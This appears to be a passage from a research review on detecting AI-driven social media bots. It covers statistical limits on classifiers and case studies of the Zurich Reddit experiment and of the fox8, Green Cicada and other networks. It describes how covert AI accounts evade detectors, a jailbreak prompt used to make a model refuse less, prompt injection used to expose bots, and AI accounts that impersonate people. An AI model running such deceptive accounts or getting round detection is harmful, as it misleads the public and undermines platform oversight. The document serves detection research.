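Acquiring followers also takes money or time, though often not much. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* reports a price as low as $12 for 1,000 fake followers. The accounts in the German experiment gained about 1,350 followers in eight days, or around 50 each, through automatic following. Better posts might attract real followers faster, but a model cannot simply give an account an established audience.

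Setting up the accounts also takes work. Grimme and colleagues found that creating 30 fake accounts was more tedious than programming them, and each needed a phone number before software could control it. Operators save money by sharing network addresses and devices between accounts, which leaves traces in the platform's private records. An operator who uses a commercial language model also needs an account with an AI company, which creates a trace that older bots did not leave.

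### A limit on any detector

If AI-driven accounts come to resemble human accounts in every field a researcher can see, no classifier could separate them. When the resemblance is only partial, the total variation distance between the two groups limits how well any classifier can separate them.

The total variation distance between two groups is the largest difference, over all sets of feature values, between the share of one group and the share of the other that fall within the set. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap. The made-up figures below show how many posts a day three kinds of account publish.

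| Posts a day | Humans | Old-style bots | AI-driven accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 70% | 20% | 65% |
| 5 to 50 | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| More than 50 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

The best rule for separating old-style bots from humans flags every account with five or more posts a day. It flags 80% of the bots and 30% of the humans. No other rule based on these three categories gives a larger difference, so the total variation distance is 0.50. The same rule flags 35% of AI-driven accounts, and their distance from humans is only 0.05.

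Every classifier with a threshold works like this. It flags some set of feature values, its recall is the share of bots in that set, and its false positive rate is the share of humans in it. It follows that:

recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit for text, but it applies equally to metadata. The paper also shows that an ideal classifier can reach the limit. In the example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of humans could catch at most 10% of the AI-driven accounts. A recall of 0.80 at that false positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.75.

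The limit depends on which features a researcher can see. Additional features can increase the distance but never reduce it, so a platform with device and payment records may be able to detect accounts that outsiders cannot.

A large distance also does not mean that an old classifier will work. Operators might aim for a moderate rate, so that every AI-driven account published between 5 and 50 posts a day. Only 25% of humans post at that rate, which would make the distance 0.75. A classifier that had learned to flag accounts with more than 50 posts a day would catch none of these accounts. Retraining would make them easy to detect, but researchers would first need some labelled examples.

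If software chooses a quarter of a cyborg's actions and a person chooses the rest, the distance for a single randomly chosen action is a quarter of what it would be under full automation. This assumes that the person behaves like other humans and that the software behaves as it would if it ran the account alone.

### Evidence from many posts or accounts

Researchers can usually judge an account from more than one post. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a small difference becomes detectable with enough samples, with a suspected Twitter bot as their motivating example. If the samples are independent, the distance between the two groups' collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as posts are added.

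Suppose 30% of human posts and 40% of bot posts are replies. If a detector uses only one post per account, its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. With 100 posts per account, flagging accounts with at least 35 replies would catch about 87% of bots and wrongly flag about 16% of humans. With 400 posts per account and a threshold of 140 replies, it would catch about 98% of bots and wrongly flag about 2% of humans.

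In the analysis by Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed for detection grows in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one sample. If a cyborg's distance is a quarter of a fully automated account's, detecting it would take about 16 times as many posts.

The researchers also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. When a simple detector received two passages from the same kind of source instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Those passages were much longer than typical political comments, so both figures would probably be lower on social media.

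The reply-rate example has a more serious simplification: it assumes that every human replies in 30% of their posts. Real rates vary, and if many people reply in 40% of their posts, a bot that does the same will look like one of them even after 10,000 posts. More posts give a more precise estimate of an account's reply rate, but this doesn't help if the rate is common among humans. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, which one person's posts are, and find that more samples are needed. For metadata, however, the variation between people may limit detection more than the number of posts does.

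Researchers may also be unable to get extra samples. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey, suggests prompting a Twitter bot repeatedly to get more text. This could work on a bot that answers strangers, but a covert account may not reply, and a new account may serve its purpose before it has published many posts.

Researchers can instead combine evidence from many accounts. An account that replies in 40% of its posts is unremarkable, but 300 supposedly unrelated accounts that all reply at almost exactly that rate would be suspicious. This avoids the problem of variation between people, because the evidence is the lack of variation within the group. However, researchers need a way to find the right group. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* also warns that small, loosely coordinated botnets may leave too little evidence, and that closely coordinated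 people can look automated.

### Correcting the estimated share of bots

A study may need to know how many bots took part in a debate without identifying each one. Simply counting flagged accounts gives the wrong answer, but statisticians have a standard correction. If p is the true share of bots, then:

share flagged = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

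González and colleagues call this method Adjusted Classify and Count. It works well when only the number of bots changes, because recall and the false positive rate then stay the same. They add that this condition is hard to meet or check in practice. The method becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because it divides by the difference between them. That difference cannot exceed the total variation distance, so bots that closely resemble humans are hard to count as well as to identify.

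Take 10,000 accounts and a classifier whose recall was 0.80 and false positive rate 0.05 when researchers tested it on older bots. The accounts include 100 old-style bots, 300 AI-driven accounts that the classifier flags no more often than humans, and 9,600 humans. The classifier flags:

- 80 of the 100 old-style bots
- 15 of the 300 AI-driven accounts
- 480 of the 9,600 humans

The total is 575, or 5.75% of all accounts. The correction gives a bot share of (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%, while the true share is 4%.

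The total would also be 575 if the 300 AI-driven accounts were human, as in the earlier example with 100 bots. It would stay the same with any number of AI-driven accounts in place of humans:

| Old-style bots | AI-driven accounts | Humans | Flagged | Corrected bot share | True bot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 575 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 300 | 9,600 | 575 | 1% | 4% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 6,900 | 575 | 1% | 31% |

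A stable estimate therefore does not show that AI-driven accounts are rare, and the estimate could fall as they multiply. If the classifier flagged only 2% of them, perhaps because they avoided the hyperactive posting that gets some people flagged, then 3,000 AI-driven accounts would reduce the number of flagged accounts to 485. The formula would then give a negative share, which researchers would normally report as zero.

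The formula gives the correct share when it uses the classifier's actual recall. On the mixture with 300 AI-driven accounts, that recall is 95 out of 400, or 23.75%, so the estimated share is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.2375 − 0.05) = 0.04. But researchers cannot calculate the new recall without labelled AI-driven accounts from the population they are studying.

A different method has the same weakness. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) explains that researchers can assume either that each class keeps the same distribution of scores or that the probability of an account being a bot stays the same at each score. Its examples of suitable classifiers include Botometer. The correction above uses the first assumption. To use the second, researchers label a sample by hand, find the share of bots at each score, and apply those shares to later data.

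If they had done this before the AI-driven accounts arrived, they would have found 80 bots among the 575 flagged accounts and 20 among the 9,425 that passed. The later data contains the same numbers of flagged and passed accounts, so this method again gives 100 bots, or 1%. Wu and Resnick find that estimates from stronger classifiers lose less accuracy when such assumptions fail, but this helps only if the classifier is also strong on the new kind of bot.

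The remedy is to label a fresh random sample that includes accounts the classifier passed as human. An audit of flagged accounts alone would miss the 285 of 300 AI-driven accounts that passed. Those 285 make up about 3% of the passed accounts, so a random sample of 200 passed accounts would contain about six. If the labelers mistook those six for humans, they would again conclude that about 1% of the accounts were bots.

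## Experiments with accounts built by researchers

Researchers who study existing accounts can rarely confirm who or what runs them. When they build the accounts themselves, they know what runs each one, and they can vary one trait at a time and compare the results. But they also decide how the accounts behave, and a real operator might decide differently.

### Crude bots that people accepted

The first experiments measured whether people would connect with bots, not whether a classifier could detect them. Boshmaf and colleagues (2011) ran a network of bots on Facebook that sent friend requests to real users. They reported success rates of 80% in the most favourable cases, according to *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014).

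Freitas and colleagues created 120 Twitter bots and ran them for 30 days. They varied each bot's profile gender, activity level, method of producing tweets and the kind of user it followed. Half the bots only reposted other people's tweets as their own. The other half also posted tweets generated by a Markov model, such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see". The model chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous two words in a sample of real tweets.

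The team counted followers and interactions (replies, mentions, retweets and likes). The bots gained 4,999 follows from 1,952 users and 2,128 interactions from 1,187 users. More than a fifth of the bots had over 100 followers by the end of the month, at a time when 46% of Twitter users had fewer than 100.

Such crude bots succeeded partly because people on Twitter often wrote informally and ungrammatically, so a broken sentence did not stand out. They also reposted tweets written by people. A follow is weak evidence that the bots fooled anyone, because people can follow an account back without reading it.

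Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots, most of them among the last 30 that the team created. Freitas and colleagues suggest that Twitter had become suspicious of so many new accounts from the same network addresses, and that the Markov tweets were poor. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the last 30 bots all used the Markov model. Those 30 were also all in the less active group, so Twitter probably didn't suspend them for posting too often.

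This overlap also weakens the study's most surprising result, that bots that posted Markov tweets received more interactions than bots that only reposted. The comparison left out suspended bots, most of which were less active Markov bots. The remaining Markov bots were therefore more active on average, and more active bots received more interactions whatever they posted.

### Whether people recognise AI accounts

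Bots that run on language models don't write the broken sentences that earlier bots did. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) put people and AI bots on a private server running Mastodon, an open-source social network. The bots had ten personas and ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all models from 2023. According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the experiment had three rounds of four days each, and after each round the participants said which accounts they thought were bots.

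People correctly classified accounts as bots or humans 42% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from coin tosses. The 42% figure does not separate bots mistaken for humans from humans mistaken for bots.

Two features of the design affected the result in opposite directions. The participants knew that bots were present, which should have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. But they were also playing roles. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), which reuses the data, reports that each participant received a persona written in the same way as the bots' prompts. This probably made the participants harder to tell from the bots than real users would be.

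The choice of persona affected people's guesses much more than the choice of model. Brenner had expected Llama 2, the smallest model, to do worse, but in short social media conversations it was about as hard to spot as the others.

Metadata might have identified the bots better than the participants did. The 30 bots wrote 2,566 responses, about 86 each, while the 36 people wrote 459, about 13 each. The researchers did not test whether post counts could separate the two groups, and the gap partly reflects how they set up the software. Still, people's failure to recognise AI accounts does not mean that the accounts' metadata looks human.

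Results with newer models are similar. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants failed to identify the human Reddit conversation in 39% of cases, and longer conversations did not significantly help them. Many said the AI conversations were too polite and formal and lacked slang.

Running bots does not seem to make people more confident that they can spot one. Vassar and colleagues surveyed students before and after the four-week competition in which they ran AI bots, and found no significant change in their confidence. The survey did not test whether the students had become better at spotting bots.

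### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. In this section of Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. For some comments, other language models first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the reply.

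According to the news site iAfrica, the researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is weaker evidence than the Notre Dame result, because nobody asked the users to judge the accounts, and someone who suspected a bot could have said nothing.

The comments did differ from human ones as a group. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. Compared with counter-arguments written by people on the same forum, the comments were more adversarial, appealed to authority more often and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. About 43% claimed an identity for their author, such as a profession or personal history.

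The released data also contains two patterns that anyone could find without reading the comments. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never posted twice in the same discussion. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long. Jaidka and Ahmed do not report these figures for human users, so it is unclear how unusual either pattern was.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. Critics raised several objections:

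- **Consent.** Nobody had agreed to take part. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that participants in a study must learn of its risks even when those are low.
- **Profiling.** The software inferred personal traits of people who did not know that they were being studied.
- **False identities.** Accounts invoked personal trauma or claimed to belong to racial and religious groups. A statement in the AI Incident Database lists the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated among those the experiment wronged.
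- **Harm to the forum.** The same statement argues that the experiment undermined the forum as a place for civil debate, and public trust in science as well.

Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but a spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers decided not to publish their results.

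The argument for studying such accounts is that they exist whether or not scientists look at them. Jaidka and Ahmed write that if researchers ignore real deployments, they can debate the models' persuasive abilities only in the abstract. But Jaidka and Ahmed analysed comments that were already public, which is much easier to justify than running the accounts.

### BotSim: simulated bots among recorded humans

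Simulation avoids the problem of consent. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026), for example, keeps its AI agents in a closed environment and feeds them live posts from the social network Bluesky. The best-known dataset of this kind is BotSim-24, described in *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024). It combines 1,907 real Reddit users, whose posts the team collected from six news forums, with 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics while also discussing other news.

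The software gave the model recent posts, and the model both selected which to reply to and wrote the replies. The team also designed the bots with published detection methods in mind, and detectors lose accuracy when accounts are adapted to them.

Qiao and colleagues then trained 11 existing kinds of detector on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The table groups the results by the information each detector used.

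| Information used | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|
| Ten metadata numbers per account (four methods) | 71–78% |
| Text only (one method) | 51% |
| Text and metadata (one method) | 68% |
| Text, metadata and links between accounts (five methods) | 73–90% |

A program that labeled every account human would have been right 66% of the time, so metadata alone improved accuracy by only about 6 to 12 percentage points.

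On TwiBot-20, an older Twitter dataset, the same four metadata methods were 80–86% accurate, about 24 to 30 points better than always giving the more common answer. Language models can't be credited with the whole difference between the two datasets, because BotSim-24 also lacks the verified-mark shortcut that Hays and colleagues found in TwiBot-20 and comes from a different platform with different metadata.

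The best result, 90%, is partly an artefact of how the dataset was built. The detectors that produced it use a map of who replied to whom. The human accounts in BotSim-24 were recorded before the simulation, so no human ever replies to a bot, and a detector can learn that any account with replies from humans is human. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they reversed some of the links to imitate humans replying to bots, accuracy at first fell.

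The team split the accounts at random, so the training and test bots came from the same simulator, model and instructions. The metadata scores, already modest, may therefore be even lower for AI-driven accounts built by somebody else.

### TRACE-Bot: high scores within one botnet

The detector TRACE-Bot, which turns an account's history into a string of letters and compresses it, did much better. Wang and colleagues tested it on BotSim-24 and on fox8, a real botnet of 1,140 accounts that Yang and Menczer found because some of its posts revealed their origin. They also ran it with one kind of data at a time to see which information mattered.

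| Data given to the detector | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of posts, retweets and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Scores from two AI-text detectors only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

With profile data alone, TRACE-Bot did as well on fox8 as it did with all its data, and slightly better on BotSim-24. These results don't show that creation dates and follower counts would do as well by themselves, because the profile data also includes names and self-descriptions, whose wording TRACE-Bot analyses with a language model, GPT-2.

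The wording of usernames and descriptions probably explains much of the result on BotSim-24, where detectors using ten metadata numbers reached at most 78%. GPT-4o-mini wrote both for the bots, so they may share a style that GPT-2 can pick up. Wang and colleagues did not test the numbers without the words, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The fox8 result has a similar weakness. All the bots came from one botnet, while the human accounts came from four older research datasets. The study's example of a successful detection is an account called "BTC Hope", whose description is full of cryptocurrency hashtags. A classifier could learn to recognise the botnet's main subject, much as an earlier one could recognise people who had tweeted about earthquakes.

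Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random and never trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The training data therefore included bots closely related to every test bot, which a leave-one-botnet-out test is meant to prevent. The bots also seem to have been very alike, since TRACE-Bot still reached an F1 score of 0.90 on fox8 with only a tenth of the labelled training accounts.

The order of an account's actions is the most purely behavioural signal in the table. It worked fairly well on fox8, whose accounts probably followed fixed rules, but was barely better than chance on BotSim-24, where a model chose many of the actions. (Chance was about 50%, since a detector that flagged almost every account was right half the time.) An older method based on similar sequences showed the same pattern, scoring 82% on fox8 and 53% on BotSim-24. These results fit the idea that a script leaves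 regularities that a model choosing its own actions does not, though the datasets also differ in platform and in how their creators built them.

The paper mistakenly lists 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots in BotSim-24, almost exactly the reverse of the original dataset. If the labels were also swapped in the experiment, accuracy would stay the same, but the reported recall for bots would be the share of humans classified correctly.

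### A text classifier tested on a real botnet

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* includes a stricter test than TRACE-Bot does. Trokhymovych and colleagues collected 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram. They then had two language models imitate each author's reply in the same discussion, and trained classifiers to tell the real messages from the imitations using only the text.

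The researchers reported their results as AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first column of figures below gives results for test messages from the same collection as each classifier's training data. The other two give results for fox8, which none of the classifiers were trained on.

| Classifier | Single posts, same collection | Single posts, fox8 | Whole accounts, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
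| New classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| New classifier built on mBERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial, an earlier dataset | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| OSM-Det, an earlier detector | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.861 |

All four detectors were nearly perfect on familiar data and much worse on single posts from the fox8 botnet. For the scores in the first column, the new classifiers' training data did not include the test authors, but it did include imitations by the same two models. OSM-Det, which had the highest score on familiar data, fell to 0.62 on fox8.

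As Chakraborty and colleagues' theory predicts, the results were much better when the researchers classified whole accounts by averaging the scores of all of each account's posts. With only 20 posts per account, the mBERT classifier reached about 0.97.

Short posts are also harder to classify. On the researchers' own data, the XLM-RoBERTa classifier had an AUC of 0.92 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150. Many of the Philippine operation's comments of ten words or fewer would fall in or near the shortest group.

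This classifier could not have succeeded by memorising fox8's names or subjects, because its training messages came from other platforms and other models. Its account-level result is therefore better evidence than TRACE-Bot's accuracy of 98.5%. But Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that fox8 is easy to detect. Its text dates from 2023, and Yang and Menczer found it through posts that openly revealed its use of AI. More careful operators with newer models could be much harder to detect.

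The study did not test metadata, although the researchers expect that adding it would help. One of its results conflicts with an older metadata signature, the finding by Gilani and colleagues that bots posted more links than humans. Links appeared at a rate of 4.2% in the real messages and only 0.6% in the imitations, so a classifier trained on the older pattern would have labelled the real messages as bot-written and the imitations as human. This reversal may not apply to real campaigns, because the models in the study had no website to promote.

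None of the three projects trained a classifier on the metadata of one group of AI-driven accounts and tested it on another. Their scores therefore cannot show whether AI-driven accounts share any metadata signature, even a new one.

### What simulated accounts cannot show about operators

Some metadata in a simulation is invented. In BotSim, GPT-4o-mini generated the date and time of each post as part of its output, and the software only required a reply to be later than the message it answered. The timestamps are therefore the model's estimates of when a person might post. A real AI-driven account's timestamps depend on when its software runs, how quickly the model responds and whether the operator switches the software off at night.

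Simulated bots also do not need phone numbers, old accounts bought from a vendor or network addresses, so BotSim-24 has no traces of these. Network addresses may have led Twitter to suspend the last of Freitas and colleagues' bots. A detector tested on BotSim-24 cannot use such evidence, so its score does not show how well a platform that has it could detect bots.

Simulations also cannot show what operators want or how much effort they will put in. Qiao and colleagues gave their bots varied interests and designed them to resist detection. A firm paid to inflate a politician's retweet count might do neither, which would make its accounts easier to detect. A patient operator might use several models, rewrite the prompts and have staff edit the posts, and those accounts could be harder to detect than any in BotSim-24.

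In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) generated networks of AI bots, with personas, tweets and interactions, and compared them with data on real bots and humans. The simulated bots differed from both groups in their language and network structure. A detector trained on such bots might learn to recognise simulated accounts but miss the ones that operators run on real platforms.

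## AI-driven accounts that outside researchers found

Researchers without access to a platform's private records have found several networks of real accounts that posted AI-written text. These accounts' metadata is better evidence about covert operations than data from simulations, although the researchers usually had to guess who was responsible.

### fox8

In early 2023, ChatGPT usually refused forbidden requests with a message that included the words "as an AI language model". Operators of AI-driven accounts who posted its output unchecked sometimes published these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. When they checked 100 of the accounts by hand, about 76 seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written, rather than to bots.

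Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, all registered within two days in February 2023. One of them, fox8.news, has no connection to the news outlet fox8.com. The sites copied their articles from established publishers and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer selected the 1,140 accounts that had both posted the phrase and linked to one of these sites, and named the botnet fox8.

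The accounts had few of the traditional signs of a bot. On average they had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts. They had posted an average of about 150 tweets, which is very few for accounts that were mostly more than seven years old. They posted a balanced mix of original tweets (26%), replies (36%) and retweets or quotes (38%). Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites.

Yang and Menczer ran Botometer on the accounts. With a threshold of 2.5 on its five-point scale, recall was almost zero, both for the overall score and for the scores for different kinds of bot. Botometer analyses text and social connections as well as metadata, so this result cannot show how well a classifier that used only metadata would have done. It also does not prove that ChatGPT caused the low recall, because Botometer had missed nearly all the bursty bots in the tests by Echeverría and colleagues,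 and those bots did not use a language model.

Yang and Menczer next tried two tools for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero gave scores near zero to everything, even tweets in which the model identified itself. OpenAI's detector, which scored text from 0 to 100, was more useful. They averaged its scores for each account's tweets and compared the bots with 1,140 human accounts from older datasets. The bots averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6. A threshold of 52.7 gave the best F1 score, 0.84.

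F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a dataset that is half bots, flagging every account gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. The spread of the scores suggests that most of the errors were humans flagged as bots. The humans' averages varied much more than the bots' did, with a standard deviation of 9.7 compared with 2.6. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the threshold flags about 97% of the bots and about a third of the humans, which gives an F1 of 0.84.

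A detector that flags a third of humans makes far too many mistakes for use on a real platform. When Yang and Menczer applied the same threshold to 1,986 random accounts in May 2023, it flagged 815 (41%). They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could definitely link to a language model. Many of the false alarms were accounts with one or two very short tweets. The texts "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60. Classifiers that other researchers later trained or tested on fox8 did better, but mostly on data from this one botnet.

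fox8 was a commercial operation rather than a political one. It promoted cryptocurrency and the three websites, and the accounts replied to and retweeted one another to make their posts look popular. Yang and Menczer did not measure how many people visited the sites or installed the software, so nobody knows whether it worked.

### Digital Yard Signs

In September 2024 the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, which studies influence operations, exposed a network of at least 686 political accounts on X (Linvill and Warren, 2024, *Digital Yard Signs*). The accounts posted more than 130,000 replies during the 2024 American election campaign. They supported Donald Trump and other Republicans, criticised Democrats and took sides in two Republican primaries. They also commented on sports, probably to look like ordinary users.

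Linvill and Warren do not explain how they first found the network, but its posts revealed that it used AI. In May 2024, one account introduced itself to a senator as a language model trained by OpenAI. In June, the operator switched to Dolphin, a model adapted to refuse fewer requests. Dolphin often added notes about how it had followed its instructions. Its creator had published a prompt telling the model that a kitten would die each time it refused, and the operator had apparently copied this prompt, since some posts mentioned saving kittens.

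The leaked instructions quoted in the study cover political viewpoint, length, hashtags and topics to avoid, but not when to post or whom to answer. The network therefore seems to have used a model to write and other software to choose which posts to answer.

The accounts' metadata was crude, since they were at most a few months old and had an average of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake. They posted only replies and never answered real users who responded, although a language model could have written the answers. But the accounts averaged only about 190 posts each over eight months or less, so a search for hyperactive accounts might have missed them.

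Accounts that post AI-written text therefore do not necessarily have human-like metadata. The operator of fox8 posted generated text from old accounts with varied activity, while this operator posted similar text from new accounts with hardly any real followers. Many of the new accounts still had a banner image that matched the profile picture, and Linvill and Warren think that a person made at least some of these design choices.

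Linvill and Warren do not report testing the accounts with a bot classifier. A simple rule that flagged new accounts that had few followers and posted only replies would have caught most of the network. It would also have flagged some real newcomers, but estimating how many would require a sample of ordinary accounts.

By mid-September 2024 the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one response for every 23 posts. But replies appear beneath other people's posts, so people can see them even if the account has no followers. A typical reply got several dozen views. Even 30 views each would add up to almost 4 million, although views don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The network's preferred candidates lost both Republican primaries.

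### PromptPasta and the Bot Blocker study

In *PromptPasta* (2025), Alethea, a company that sells software for detecting online manipulation, described a network of at least 400 accounts on X that used a language model to write many versions of the same message. The accounts praised members of the second Trump administration, especially the press secretary Karoline Leavitt and the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Operators of such networks have traditionally used "copypasta", a block of text that each account copies and pastes, but matching software finds identical posts easily. This network avoided identical text by varying the wording.

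Alethea's software detected coordination among some of the accounts, mainly from their attributes and posting behaviour. The rest of the network was harder to find because language models had varied the wording of the posts, which made text less useful than metadata as a clue.

There is less evidence of AI use here than in *Digital Yard Signs*. One account posted what looked like an error message from a language model. Alethea got exactly the same words from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in some of its attempts, but calls the result inconclusive. It also asked Gemini where the message came from. Gemini's answer, Google, adds little because a model cannot reliably identify the source of a sentence. The many near-identical replies are better evidence.

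The operator had created most of the accounts in batches on the same dates, which did not match any event that would have drawn many people to X. Some accounts shared a profile picture. The accounts posted only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post but sometimes within a minute. Nearly all the activity fell between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays.

Much of this would look normal in a single account. The network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account, and posted no links or images. The bots studied by Gilani and colleagues posted more links and uploaded more data than humans did, so a classifier trained on those accounts could easily misclassify a PromptPasta account as human. Many people post only on working days, but 400 unconnected people are much less likely to all do so from accounts created on a few shared dates.

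Alethea did not use a classifier that scores accounts individually. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, so most of the network was apparently still active when the investigation ended.

Alethea gives no engagement figures, but some of the network's posts undercut its apparent purpose. One group of about 140 accounts had praised the administration for promising to release files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. After the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list", some of these accounts defended the decision and others accused Trump of lying. Alethea thinks the model's posts reflected the mood of the online discussion instead of a fixed script. If so, the operator needed fewer writers but had less control over the message.

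The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* describes a study of more than 1,360 pro-Trump accounts on X by the Bot Blocker Project, a group that tracks bots. According to The Insider, the Clemson researchers and Alethea had detected the network first. These accounts may therefore include some of Alethea's 400, so adding the two figures could count some accounts twice.

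About 80% of these accounts were created in September and October 2024. A quarter of the posts implied a writing speed of more than 200 words per minute, and the accounts always left at least 10 seconds between posts. For example, a 40-word post that appears 10 seconds after the previous one implies a speed of 240 words per minute. No person could type that fast, but a person could paste prepared text that quickly. The speeds are good evidence that nobody typed the posts on the spot, and the 10-second minimum suggests a setting in a program. Neither shows that a language model wrote the text, and The Insider does not mention AI writing in this network.

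The Insider reports that the network got 4.7 million views in total and "received" 123,000 replies. That number may instead be the replies that the bots posted. If so, each reply averaged about 38 views, close to the several dozen that Linvill and Warren reported.

In another article, The Insider describes groups of "MAGA" accounts that Bot Blocker found through similar clues. In the largest group, based in Vietnam, almost all the accounts claimed to be in Boston, and many listed the same birth year or even the same birthday. Some accounts in these groups slipped from English into Vietnamese or Burmese, which exposed them.

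### Green Cicada and its stolen accounts

In August 2024 the Australian security company CyberCX (2024) reported finding at least 5,000 accounts on X that were almost certainly controlled by a system based on a language model. It named them the Green Cicada Network and linked the system to China. The accounts reworded other people's political posts and amplified divisive ones, mostly about the United States. CyberCX thought that the system was still experimental and that one person with powerful home equipment could have built it.

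Mistakes exposed much of the network. CyberCX used errors in malformed posts to infer how the system worked. People also exposed suspected accounts by prompt injection, which means sending a language model a message that overrides its operator's instructions. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) shows two such accounts, both created in June 2023. Their profile pictures were easy to trace to Russian websites. Activity across the network rose sharply in July, but most of its 5,000 accounts were dormant in August, and CyberCX did not expect the network to have much political influence while they remained dormant.

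A smaller network with similar habits appeared later. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes AI-assisted accounts that claimed to be in Australia, the United States or the Philippines but very likely originated in China. The Australian news site Crikey reports 27 "Australian" accounts, 62 "American" and 41 "Filipino". The Clemson researchers connected the accounts to Green Cicada through similar phrasing, word counts, hashtags and network structure. Some posts contained leaked prompts, including a request for a news event to write about.

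The operators had stolen all 27 Australian accounts from real people. A stolen account comes with a genuine creation date, real followers and years of human activity, so a classifier that uses these features mostly measures the previous owner. Crikey reports that the accounts averaged 650 followers and that some hijacked profiles had between 3,000 and 68,000. A single account with 68,000 followers would raise the average for 27 accounts above 2,500, so either the reported average leaves out the largest accounts or those accounts belonged to another part of the network.

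Account theft leaves a different trace, a change in the account's behaviour. Several accounts had posted about other subjects, and in a different pattern, before June 2025. A detector could look for such changes by comparing each account's recent behaviour with its past, but people also change their habits when they move house, change jobs or take up a cause.

X had also begun to show where an account was based and which regional version of its app it used to connect. Many of the supposedly Australian accounts appeared to be in Australia, probably because the operators used virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location. But X listed some accounts in the network as connected through its "China Android App", and eight had information that pointed directly to China. Earlier bot researchers did not have this kind of metadata. It is evidence that an account's identity is false, but it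 doesn't show that the account is automated, since a person in China posting by hand would get the same label.

None of the published reports on the 2026 network mentions a bot classifier. The network's accounts received little engagement. X suspended the whole network after Crikey asked about the accounts, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) newsletter *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026).

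### Similar metadata without AI-written posts

*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026), which the Clemson group published a month later, is a useful comparison. It describes at least 62 accounts linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Some posed as Latina women in the Americas and others as people from Scotland, England and Ireland. The Jerusalem Post, which counts 61 accounts, reports that the study found "no sign" that a language model had written the posts, and that some posts contained errors typical of people. Many profile pictures were AI-generated or stolen. Linvill told PolitiFact that campaigns of this kind create their accounts by hand.

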